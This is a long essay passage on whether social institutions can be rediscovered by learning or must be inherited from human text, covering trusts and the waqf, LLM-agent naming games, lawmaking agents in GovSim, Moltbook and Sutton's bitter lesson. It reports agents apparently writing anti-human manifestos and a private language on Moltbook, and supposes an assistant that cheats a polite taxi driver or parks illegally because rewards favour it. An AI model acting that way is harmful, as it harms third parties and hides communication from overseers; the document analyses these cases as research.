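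Molho and colleagues add that one person can experiment with a bow but not with a court, so people have fewer variants of courts to choose from. Results are also hard to judge, because a new law may take decades to show its effects and people with different interests will disagree about whether it worked. When experimenters made the comparison easy by letting participants move between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't, most ended up in the first, where earnings were higher.

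This is an argument from existing research, and Molho and colleagues propose experiments that would test it directly. If they are right, the slow development of human institutions leaves room for learning from scratch to do better. A simulator can run thousands of societies in parallel and simulate a century in an afternoon, which would largely solve the problems of having few variants to compare and waiting a long time for results. Its agents might find better institutions than humans have, but someone would still have to decide whether a law that helps tenants and hurts landlords counts as better.

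### How two sets of courts produced the trust

The English trust shows how a legal form can come from an accident of organisation. In medieval England, a landowner leaving on crusade might transfer his land to friends who promised to hold it for his family. Others did the same to choose who would have the land after they died, which the law did not generally let them do by will, or to avoid payments to their lords. The trust grew out of what happened when the friends broke their promise:

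1. The common-law courts treated the friends as the owners, because the transfer had made them so. The family had no claim that these courts would hear.
2. The family could petition the king's chancellor, who had a separate court and decided cases by conscience.
3. The chancellor didn't deny that the friends owned the land. He ordered them, as owners, to use it for the family, and could jail them if they refused.
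4. Later chancellors enforced the duty against other people too, such as the friends' heirs and buyers who knew about the promise. The family's right then bound so many people that it came to look like a second kind of ownership.

Henry VIII was losing revenue because of the practice and attacked it by statute in 1536, but lawyers found a way around the statute, and the modern trust developed from their workaround. Parliament merged the two sets of courts in the 1870s but kept both kinds of ownership. According to Thévenoz's *Trusts*, trusts are now an integral part of every legal system derived from English law.

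Unlike a promise, a trust affects people who never agreed to it. Hansmann and Mattei (1998) asked in *Functions of Trust Law* whether ordinary contracts could do the same job. They concluded that trust law's main benefit is keeping some assets separate from others when creditors come to collect, which contracts can't easily do.

Suppose an uncle gives his friend £100,000 to hold for his niece. The friend also has £50,000 of his own, owes his creditors £150,000, and goes bankrupt.

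- With only a contract, all £150,000 goes into one pot, and the niece's claim brings the total owed to £250,000. Everyone gets 60p in the pound, so she receives £60,000.
- With a trust, her £100,000 never enters the pot. She gets all of it, and the creditors share the other £50,000.

To get the same protection by contract, the friend would need the consent of every creditor, including future ones. The essential function of a trust is therefore to let one person manage a fund for another while protecting it from the manager's creditors. English courts achieved this by splitting ownership in two.

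### The waqf and the civil-law substitutes

Islamic law had a similar device, the waqf, several centuries before the English trust. A founder permanently gives up property, such as a shop or a field, and a manager spends its income on whatever the founder named, which could be a mosque, a school or the founder's own descendants. Many jurists hold that the property then belongs to God. The manager never owns it, so his creditors have no claim to it.

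If the waqf and the trust arose separately, they would be a good example of two societies reaching the same solution. Some historians suspect that crusaders or friars brought the idea of the waqf to England, but the evidence is circumstantial.

Countries whose law descends from Roman law, known as civil-law countries, usually treat ownership as a single thing that can't be divided between a manager and a beneficiary. Clarry takes this view of ownership as what distinguishes the civil-law tradition from the common-law one. He finds that legal institutions in different traditions serve similar functions only "to a greater or lesser extent", and the substitutes bear him out:

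| Device | How it works | Where it falls short of a trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Waqf** | The founder gives up the property and a manager runs it | The purpose is hard to change, and selling the property normally needs a judge's permission |
| **German *Treuhand*** | The manager becomes full owner and owes the beneficiary a duty | Protection from the manager's creditors often doesn't cover property he bought from others |
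| **Foundation** | A new legal person owns the property | Many countries require official approval and a lasting purpose |
| **French *fiducie* (2007)** | The manager keeps the assets in a separate fund | Only certain professionals can be managers, and nobody can use it to make a gift |

A foundation can fund a museum as well as a trust can, but it is a clumsy way to hold £100,000 for a niece until she turns 21. Quebec came closest to covering all the uses of a trust without splitting ownership between trustee and beneficiary, because its civil code treats the trust fund as property that belongs to nobody.

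A learner that faced the niece's problem might well invent a protected fund, since several legal systems have some version of one. The French and Quebec versions are poor evidence of independent discovery, though, because their drafters already knew the English trust. The learner would have little reason to invent two kinds of ownership unless its simulated kingdom happened to have two sets of courts that would not overrule each other.

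### The functional method and its critics

Comparative lawyers use the term "functional method" for comparing institutions that do the same job, such as the trust and the waqf. *Comparative Law*, an entry in a Max Planck Institute encyclopedia, credits Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz with popularising the method, which assumes that law responds to social problems and that all societies face essentially the same ones. Proponents also presume that different systems will solve a problem in similar ways, so a researcher who can't find a rule's counterpart in a foreign system should suspect that she has looked under the wrong heading.

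Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, summarizes the German jurist Josef Esser's version of the idea as "institutions are contingent while problems are universal". This is very close to the claim that interaction can recover a rule's purpose but not its form.

The method works well on promises. If an aunt casually promises her nephew £10,000, English courts won't enforce the promise, because he gave nothing in return and she didn't put it in a formal deed. German courts won't enforce it either, because no notary recorded it. The doctrines have little in common, but both protect people from hasty generosity and give those who are serious a way to show it.

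The method works less well on rescues, where the same facts can lead to opposite legal results. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond normally breaks no English law, but French and German law can punish him for not helping. A defender could answer that England relies on conscience and lifeguards instead, and the method does allow non-legal institutions to count. But if anything that reduces drowning counts as a counterpart, it is hard to say what would refute the presumption. A loose definition of a greeting, which let flashing lights count as a handshake, had the same fault.

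In a later exchange, Michaels reports De Coninck's criticism that traditional functionalists assume, without proof, that societies face similar problems. Scholars who prefer cultural comparison go further and doubt that a rule can be separated from what it means to the people who live under it. For example, they might consider the horsehair wig part of what an English trial is.

Michaels distinguishes seven meanings of "function" and finds that comparative lawyers mix them without noticing that some are incompatible. Esser took a law's function to be its inherent purpose, while sociologists since Durkheim have separated a law's function from the reasons it arose. The trust illustrates the difference, since it protects beneficiaries when a trustee goes bankrupt, but nobody set up the chancellor's court for that purpose. Michaels concludes that the functional method works well for understanding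 and comparing laws but poorly for judging which is better or for unifying them.

### Whether competition makes laws alike

Laws also change in response to each other, and one school of thought expects competition to make them converge. Companies can often choose where to incorporate and which country's law governs their contracts, so a country with inconvenient rules loses business until it copies better ones. Some economists have argued since the 1970s that courts improve the law even without foreign competition, because people have more reason to sue over wasteful rules than good ones, which gives judges more chances to change the wasteful ones. The spread of trust-like laws fits the competition argument. Thévenoz describes some legal systems absorbing the trust gradually and others adopting it by statute.

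The opposing school expects early choices to persist, because replacing a law costs money even when the new one is better. For example, a better property law might save a country £2 million a year, but retraining lawyers and rewriting documents would cost £50 million. At an interest rate of 5%, the savings are worth £40 million today, so the country rationally keeps its worse law. A country writing its first property law would choose the better one, and so would a learner with no past, which is one way the learner could fail to rediscover a real legal system.

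La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer gave this view its best-known statistical support. They argued that a country's legal origin, whether English common law or continental codes, still affects how well its law protects investors. Many countries received their law from a colonial power, so they didn't choose it to suit local conditions. But colonisers also brought schools, settlers and trade, which makes the effect of law hard to isolate. Critics, including Michaels, have also disputed how these economists sort countries into legal families.

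Each school is probably right about some laws. Businesses can go elsewhere if they prefer another country's company law or its rules for commercial trusts, so countries have to compete on these laws. There is little such pressure on inheritance law, since few families move abroad to escape it. An English parent can leave an adult child nothing, subject to claims for financial support, while French law reserves part of the estate for the children. Neither country shows much sign of adopting the other's rule.

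When laws converge, they don't necessarily converge on the better rule. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967 largely because its neighbours drove on the right, and the switch didn't depend on a belief that the right was safer in itself. Competition between jurisdictions also favours whoever gets to choose among them. Several, including Alaska and the Cook Islands, attract business by letting people put their own money in trusts that their future creditors will struggle to reach. The person who sets up the trust chooses the jurisdiction, and the creditors, who would have chosen a different one, have no say.

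## Communities of language-model agents: institutions with an inherited source

In this section, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with a memory of earlier events and a set of actions it can take. Aztec courts are good evidence that similar problems produce similar institutions, because the Aztecs could not have copied them from Babylon. Language models, however, are trained on text about both societies' courts. When agents set up a tax, a court or a religion, copying is always a possible explanation, and usually the most likely one.

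These communities therefore can't show that interaction alone rediscovers human institutions, but they can show whether agents that have inherited human conventions form new ones.

### Two dozen agents settle on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game much like the one about handshakes and bows. A population consists of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picks two at random, and each names one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters. The instructions never mention that the agent belongs to a group, and nothing rewards the group for agreeing.

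Most pairs failed to match at first. By about the fifteenth round, populations built on three of the four models had settled on a single letter, while those built on Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of 200 needed about as many rounds as populations of 24. Agents also reached agreement when they could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas each of the ten would have won about a tenth of the runs if they were interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, A was favoured because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start. But a favourite also appeared in games where a lone agent with an empty memory had no measurable preference.

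Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one such case, in which agents built on Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. In their first encounter, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with a fair coin. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third encounter, M's share had risen to 56.3%. The bias toward M came from how agents responded to particular histories. An agent that had failed twice chose M 85% of the time if its partner had last chosen M, but chose Q only 45% of the time if its partner had last chosen Q. Small differences like this accumulated, and M usually won.

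The symmetry argument about left-hand and right-hand driving requires a learner that treats both options alike, and these agents don't. Nobody designed their preference for M, so it is presumably a by-product of training, much of which consists of predicting human text. If so, inherited text can bias the choice between two meaningless letters without containing any rule about them.

The tilt also affected how firmly a convention held. The researchers added agents that always used one letter to populations that had long agreed on the other. The share of such agents needed to make the rest switch ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% across the models, compared with about 25% in laboratory experiments with people. In one model, populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

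### Whether the agents were remembering

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, argue that the models were reproducing conventions from their training data. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so watching the agents agree can't show whether they worked out how to coordinate or recalled it from training. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the game's instructions and asked what they resembled, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted rapid agreement.

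In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that knowing the game doesn't tell a player which letter will win. They also asked several models, five times each, whether the instructions described one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. Advice for a two-player game would backfire in a population, because different pairs would settle on different letters. The groups also changed letters when a few stubborn agents joined, which they should not have done if they were acting out a remembered script.

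This answer is convincing about the letters. No human society has a custom of saying M to strangers, so that convention was new. The answer is less convincing about the practice of forming conventions, because the agents had already learned that a shared choice is worth sticking to. That weakness matters less given that simulated drivers in earlier experiments settled on a side of the road without being trained on any text. The naming game mainly shows that new arbitrary conventions can form on top of inherited ones, within minutes and without further training.

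Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with tied options partly because of this problem, and they concede that contamination may ruin other experiments, such as those using the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. When the researchers informally questioned models about the game in early 2024, most replied that they had based their choices on the published research. A study of whether language-model agents discover fairness in that game would therefore be measuring the influence of that research on the models.

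### Laws for a lake, written in Python

Fairness, taxes and quotas all have a large literature, so contamination from training data is a bigger worry once agents start making laws. The best-known test bed is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024. Five agents share a lake and decide each month how many fish to take. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's capacity. The agents can talk between harvests. Most models fished the lake empty, and the best model sustained the fish population in fewer than 54% of runs.

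Agents in GovSim could promise restraint, but they couldn't pass a law. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a legislature:

1. The five agents fish, then discuss what to do.
2. Each may propose one law, written as a short Python program that can change catch limits, savings, penalties, the common treasury or who belongs to the group.
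3. The software runs each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair.
4. The agents see a summary of each law and its immediate effects, and vote.
5. A law with a majority takes effect and runs again in every later round.

Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the group of five needs 35. A full lake of 100 fish can supply 50 a round indefinitely, because the 50 left behind double. In the two harsher versions, the lake's limit shrinks. In the harshest, it falls to 56 fish, which can supply 28 a round, enough for only four agents. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. There were 40 runs of each kind, five for each of eight models.

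| Lake | Lasting supply at the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to have helped when there were enough fish for everybody, but this result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Lawmaking had almost no effect when fish were scarce.

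The agents proposed 2,171 laws in these runs and enacted 531. Rehm sorted them by type:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the catch | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the harshest version, exiling someone early was one of the few ways to save the rest. Agents often drafted laws to do this and then voted them down. To find out why, Rehm took one exile law from a run and changed only when it would take effect. The law got 8% of votes when the ballot named an immediate victim and 55% when the removal would come later. With the delay, the summary still described the removal, and most voters mentioned it in their reasons.

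Two changes raised survival on the harshest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting, which led them to write and pass more exile laws. The other was starting the group with 100 units in the treasury. In ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury, all five members survived on redistributed savings, and exile rarely came up. A single agent that could enact laws without a vote reached only 15%.

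Some laws were badly written. One was meant to top up poor members' accounts but never took the money from the treasury, so the software cancelled the payment every time it fell due. The test run had not exposed the error because no members were poor yet, so no payments were due.

Rehm says the agents supply the institutions and the experimenter supplies only the world and the checks. The agents did write the text of the laws, but the world they could alter already contained a treasury, a poverty line, catch limits and a switch for membership. The same problem arises when agents are given an action that takes ten coins from a thief and are then credited with inventing the fine. The rest of the laws' content, including progressive taxes and means-tested welfare, is standard in public policy textbooks. An agent that had never read one might have found a catch limit by trial and error, but this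 experiment can't show whether it would have.

### When researchers supply the institution

Other experiments fix the institution and observe how the agents behave in it. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four buyers and four sellers trade the same goods under five sets of market rules. The buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs to supply one were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120, from three trades.

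In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, agents captured 88.6% of that gain. When the program paired buyers and sellers at random and each made one proposal, they captured 56.4%. Random pairing explains part of the shortfall, because it may match the buyer who values the good most with the seller whose cost is highest. But if every pair with something to gain had traded, random pairing would have yielded about 84% on average. The agents lost the rest by naming prices that didn't overlap.

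The ranking also depended on the model. Gemini captured 100% in the call market and 35% in a continuous auction, where traders arrive one at a time and can accept standing offers. Claude Sonnet did better in the continuous auction (81%) than in the call market (64%).

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical governments into ways of organising a team of agents. Their version of the Tang dynasty's three departments has one agent plan, another review the plan and send it back if it is poor, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. Their United States has five checkpoints in a row, and Athens puts each proposal to seven voters. All the teams did the same office tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars:

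| Organisation | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Tang China | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Edo Japan | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| United States | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Athens | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

No arrangement was best for every model. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before the reviewer approved any plan. On a harder set of 104 tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from around 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12. Each score comes from one run, so the exact rankings are uncertain, though gaps of 60 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

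Fei and colleagues conclude that groups of agents should be able to change their form of government as their abilities and tasks change. Rehm's results also suggest this, since the same legislature did better once its members could reason at length. But the seven governments stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so whether agents would reorganise themselves sensibly is still a conjecture. The researchers also wrote each institution's character into the agents' instructions, and the models' training data probably already included descriptions of Tang government. The agents' success is therefore evidence that an old design is useful, but it doesn't show that a group of agents would arrive at that design themselves.

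### Moltbook and its religion

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to offer a chance to watch agents organise themselves with nobody in charge. Within three days, agents there had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language.

People were much more involved than the headlines suggested. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found Moltbook's database unprotected. The site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and a flaw let people post as any agent.

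Li then looked for human influence in the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody prompts should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3, which suggests somebody was prompting it.

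Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to measure, Li classes the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Li examined six viral episodes and could not trace any to a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one came from the site's design, and one was mixed.

Timing is an imperfect guide to who wrote what. An agent may preach every four hours because its owner told it to in its settings file, and a faulty server can make an agent post irregularly without any action by its owner. The best evidence for using timing came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Promotional language and other signs in the posts themselves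 did not match the timing at all, so timing and content may reflect different kinds of steering.

Even if no one had prompted it directly, Crustafarianism would be poor evidence of rediscovery. The models' training data included a great deal about religions, including joke religions from the internet, and the names of the site and its software, OpenClaw, already suggested the crustacean theme. Only the combination was new, as with the letter M in the naming game.

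Everyday norms are better evidence, since fewer people had a reason to fake them. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that agents in each community converged on their own ways of interacting and objected in words when others broke them. Because of the objections, these count as norms. Agents also posted more after receiving many upvotes and tended to drop out of quarrels that people would escalate. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the activity of about 185,000 agents has many of the statistical regularities of human online communities.

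How much these similarities mean depends on how many humans were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no humans in the interaction loop, which is hard to reconcile with what Li and the security researchers found. If people wrote some of the posts, part of the resemblance to human communities is expected. Even without human posters, the agents had already learned from human forums how members scold each other.

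Moltbook's agents also interacted with each other less than the size of the community suggests. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and agents almost never engaged with those who had engaged with them. With so few repeated interactions, the community was unlikely to produce institutions that depend on reciprocity or reputation.

### What the written record gets wrong

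Language-model agents can at least inherit from text the arbitrary institutional details that no amount of self-play can supply. But the quality of what they inherit depends on the text, and people have documented some institutions much better than others.

People seldom write down what everybody around them knows, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. Much of the writing about manners concerns people who got them wrong. In Iran, the etiquette of taarof requires a guest to refuse an offer several times before accepting, and a taxi driver may wave away the fare while expecting to be paid. Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested language models on taarof scenarios in 2025. In situations that called for taarof, the models responded properly about 40% of the time, and native speakers about 80%. Some models did far better when the same scenarios were in Persian, so they had some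 knowledge of taarof that the English prompts failed to bring out.

A record can also be out of date. In September 2023, Wales cut the default speed limit on most built-up roads from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Decades of text give the old limit, so a model that relies on the figure it has seen most often will get it wrong. A driver can learn the new limit from one road sign because she knows that the latest rule replaces earlier ones. People can tell a model the date and the current law, but someone has to know which of its rules have lapsed.

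A few societies supply most of the published evidence on the ultimatum game, so a language model that takes its behaviour from that research will mostly play like a student in a rich country. In experiments with such students, proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money. Anthropologists who took the game to 15 small-scale societies found much more variety. The Machiguenga of Peru offered about a quarter on average, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half.

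Telling the model to play a Machiguenga farmer may help only for a while. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents on Moltbook drifted from their assigned roles towards the broader behaviour in their training data. *MoltNet* found that agents matched their personas less closely the more they interacted, whereas people tend to specialise. A simulated society of Inca officials might therefore end up behaving like a forum of English speakers. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that AI agents still struggle to represent multiple cultures and changing norms.

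Inherited rules can turn up where they have no use. One law in Rehm's lake required agents to save fish so that the group could reach the "threshold" for gaining a new member, but the group could never grow. Another, which passed, required the newest members to leave first in a crisis, to protect the established community. People use that rule for redundancies, where it rewards long service. But all five agents in the lake had started together, so none was newer than the others, and the order of names in the program's list probably determined who left.

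### Models whose reading stops in 1913

One way to reduce contamination is to train a model only on text written before a certain date, so that it can't have read about institutions created later. Researchers at the University of Zurich have described a family of such models, Ranke-4B, whose training texts end in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946.

Suppose a researcher asks the 1913 model how the great powers could avoid a general war. Its answer could match the United Nations Security Council, founded in 1945, at three levels. The model might propose some permanent way to settle disputes, which would address the same problem. It might propose a council in which each of the strongest states can block a decision, which would be the same kind of rule. Or it might name the five states that actually hold the veto. That would be astonishing, because the list depends on who won the Second World War,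 and a model with only 1913 knowledge would more likely include Germany and Austria-Hungary.

Even a council with vetoes would be weaker evidence of rediscovery than it seems, because the model would have read about most of the parts. European powers had been holding conferences about each other's wars since 1815, and philosophers had been proposing leagues of states for longer than that. Similarly, a 1913 model that proposed red lights for road junctions might have taken the idea from the railways, which already used red for danger. Such a model does not learn from scratch, so experiments with it test how much of a later institution follows from what people had already written.

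A researcher could ask the models with 1913 and 1929 cutoffs the same question many times and count how often each kind of answer appears. If councils are common in both models' answers, the idea was probably circulating before the First World War. If they are common only in the later model's answers, they probably come from the League of Nations, which began work in 1920. The counts would give a rough measure of how much an institution depended on events between the two dates, provided the researcher fixed the categories of answer beforehand.

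The method has practical problems. Later knowledge leaks in through misdated scans and through the modern introductions that publishers add to old books. Training such a model to answer questions takes example conversations, which can bring in modern attitudes if a modern model writes them. A researcher who asks about "a security council" has already suggested the answer. Far less digitised text survives from before 1913 than from the decades since, so the model will be weaker than a current one. Its failure to propose some institution may only mean that it reasons badly.

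The shortage of text is worse for earlier periods. The medieval trust would be an ideal test case, since a model that knew only the law of 1200 could be asked to help a crusader protect his family's land. But too little text survives from before 1200 to train a capable model, and clergy and officials wrote most of what does survive.

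## How far the bitter lesson reaches over social knowledge

People's written accounts of their institutions are patchy and often out of date, so a learner that didn't need them would be very useful. Richard Sutton's bitter lesson is the main reason to think someone could build one. Most people in this debate accept that computation has beaten hand-written theories of chess and vision, but they disagree about whether that history is relevant to knowledge of people's own customs.

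### What Sutton wants to leave out

In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he wanted to design a general mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out building in any custom, since customs like driving on the left hold only in certain places. But he also predicted that future textbooks would recommend building in "some good domain knowledge".

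His 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital is milder still. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge", he says, and in principle it doesn't conflict with learning. He complains that researchers who are fond of human knowledge tend to want it to win, and so neglect learning. He counts large language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They became capable by applying enormous computation to the internet, but the internet is finite, and he expects that to limit them.

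Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Any simulation is therefore tiny compared with the world. Sutton gave the interview itself as an example. He cared what his hosts were thinking because they had been talking about investment, and no program could generate synthetic data about their thoughts.

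Sutton wants an agent to learn from the people it actually meets, and he doesn't expect a simulated society to teach it about a real one. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he says that a worker becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and "what they like, as opposed to what average people like".

Patel pressed Sutton with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this copying "a small thing" on top of trial and error.

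Sutton may be right that the human contribution is small. In the driving experiment, the policy had thirty minutes of human data and about 63 years of simulated driving, so the human share was roughly a millionth. But that is plenty for learning which side of the road to use. Seal hunting is also an easier case for Sutton than driving on the left, because the seal and the poison stay the same whatever people do. With enough time, a learner could find a safe method by itself through trial and error, though hunters would be poisoned along the way.

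*The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson*, a reply to Sutton from the data-privacy organisation OpenMined, argues that discarding what humanity and nature have learned would mean re-running evolution, which would take a huge amount of computation. This is a good argument about evolved animals such as seals, but it has the same limit. For customs, the amount of computation hardly matters, because a second run of history could end with different ones.

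### Whose knowledge it is

Anna Rogers, who works on language processing, points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) that the essay's objection to knowledge built in by hand does not cover the human knowledge in training data. She thinks readers have overlooked this loophole.

Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to study, but text has to come from somebody, and its quality depends on why that person wrote it. She concludes that a system has to depend on human knowledge wherever that knowledge is a big part of what it models. In slides for a talk on the same argument, Rogers (2026) adds that synthetic data can teach a model the format of a summary but can't supply the facts in it.

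Her argument is about language, and it applies to some parts of institutions better than others. Agents have discovered reciprocity and the defence of territory without reading anything, so they didn't need human knowledge for those, although it would have saved time. She seems to be right about the arbitrary part of an institution, because there the system has to model what people do, and it can learn that only from human data.

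In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take a social science view of large models, grouping them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want into one number. They think it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents.

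If they are right about markets, self-play also can't recover the preferences that real people bring to an institution, even if it rediscovers the institution perfectly. Simulated traders can discover that apples should cost more when they are scarce, but not the price of apples in Leeds, which depends on how much people there like apples. Copies of an agent might similarly invent majority voting, but they couldn't work out who would win a British election.

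Farrell and colleagues criticize large language models on much the same grounds as Sutton does. They say that people and other animals build models of a changing world, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals, and that large language models don't. Both sides could accept that a system trained only on text is missing something and still disagree about whether a system should start from text.

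### Copies, people and records

A system could try to learn social rules through self-play, by interacting with people, or from human records such as statutes and driving logs. The argument from symmetry applies only to self-play, because evidence from a single local driver is enough to break the symmetry.

In a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) count interaction with people as experience. They write that a dog learns entirely from experience, "but human interaction is part of its experience". Without reading anything, a dog in Boston learns to sit when somebody says "sit", and a dog in Berlin learns to do the same for "Sitz". A dog that grew up without people would learn neither word, however clever it was.

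Javed likewise told Sequoia Capital that a system's experience should include exposure to human culture, and that the system should learn from it. This makes the programme much easier to defend, but also less radical than "from their own experience rather than from us" suggests. David Silver's company plans to train without human data, so its system could not learn this way until it was interacting with people.

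In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik, a psychologist, describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the spoon, turns the avocado over, and gets very little of it into his mouth. She sees this as an experiment. When her host asked about a child learning to use a fork properly, she said that this is a matter of conforming to a norm. A child can learn a lot about spoons by banging one on the table, but to learn the proper way to use one, he needs other people who care how he does it.

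### The newcomer's method

People learn foreign customs by trial and correction, and they learn everyday ones quickly. Suppose a newcomer has ten possible greetings to choose from, all equally likely to be the local one, and people tell her when she gets it wrong. If she never repeats a mistake, she makes 4.5 mistakes on average. With two greetings the average is half a mistake, and if she watches other people first she may make none.

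Sutton stressed to Patel that a digital agent can learn something once and pass it on by copying, while every human child has to start again. If 10,000 robots arrived in a city where one of ten possible greetings was correct and each learned alone, they would make about 45,000 mistakes in total. If one learned and the rest copied it, the total would be four or five, but they would have to learn again in the next city with different manners.

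The risk of learning by trial and error depends on which mistakes the learner makes. Rogers imagines a company that trains its customer-service chatbot on live customers, who then suffer from its errors. Getting a greeting wrong is embarrassing, but getting a drug dose or the side of the road wrong can kill the person who would have supplied the correction. Copying what others have learned reduces the number of victims, but it gives nobody a reason to volunteer as the first. A cautious designer would let the agent watch before it acts, and would probably also have it read written rules such as the highway code.

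A learner also needs to be corrected, and polite people often don't do it. Suppose an Iranian taxi driver refuses the fare out of politeness (taarof), and an AI assistant paying for its user takes him at his word. The user saves money and reports that he is satisfied. Nobody asks the driver, who has been cheated. Silver and Sutton propose rewards that combine measurements from the world with feedback from the user, and here both would encourage the assistant to do it again.

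Silver and Sutton describe this as a way for "a small amount of human data" to guide a large amount of autonomous learning, which is roughly what the half hour of human driving did. In a personal blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, barisdeniz objects that they don't explain how the process would work, such as which signal should take priority when two conflict. In the taxi driver example, one person's signal counts and the other person's never arrives. Some of the signals on their list, such as profit, income and exam results, also depend on existing institutions. An agent rewarded for its pupil's Spanish exam results is learning from the examiners, who learned their Spanish from other people.

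Even when correction is reliable, an agent learns from it only what people enforce. Suppose parking on a yellow line carries a £60 fine, wardens catch one driver in fifty, and a legal space costs £3. The illegal spot then costs £1.20 on average, so an agent that learns only from costs will park illegally every day and pay the occasional fine. Many human drivers do the same, but they know they are breaking a rule. The agent doesn't, because it cannot tell from costs alone whether a charge is a fine or a fee.

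### Rules that hardly ever come up

Suppose a legal procedure arises in one of every 10,000 dealings between people. After watching 10,000 dealings, an agent still has a 37% chance of never having seen it. After 30,000, the chance falls to 5%. But a legal system has many rare procedures. If a thousand are this rare, the agent will still not have seen about fifty of them after 30,000 dealings, and it won't know which.

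Some rules have never been applied. Britain's Regency Act 1937 provides for a regent to carry out the monarch's functions if the monarch is under 18, but every new monarch since has been an adult. Someone could have observed British life since 1937 without learning this rule, but could read the relevant sections of the Act in a few minutes.

Having a text in its training data doesn't guarantee that a system will know it. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their data and least accurate about rare ones. Rogers makes a related point about the long tail of language, the huge number of patterns that each occur rarely. Developers don't know which of these a model has missed, so they fix failures one at a time as they turn up. For a rare procedure, a system would probably do better to look up the statute when needed than to rely on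 what it absorbed in training.

### One bit for a road, a million for a civil code

The amount of human data a system needs depends on how many possibilities are left once it has worked out everything it can by itself. Learning which side of the road people drive on takes one bit because there are two options, and each doubling of the options adds another bit.

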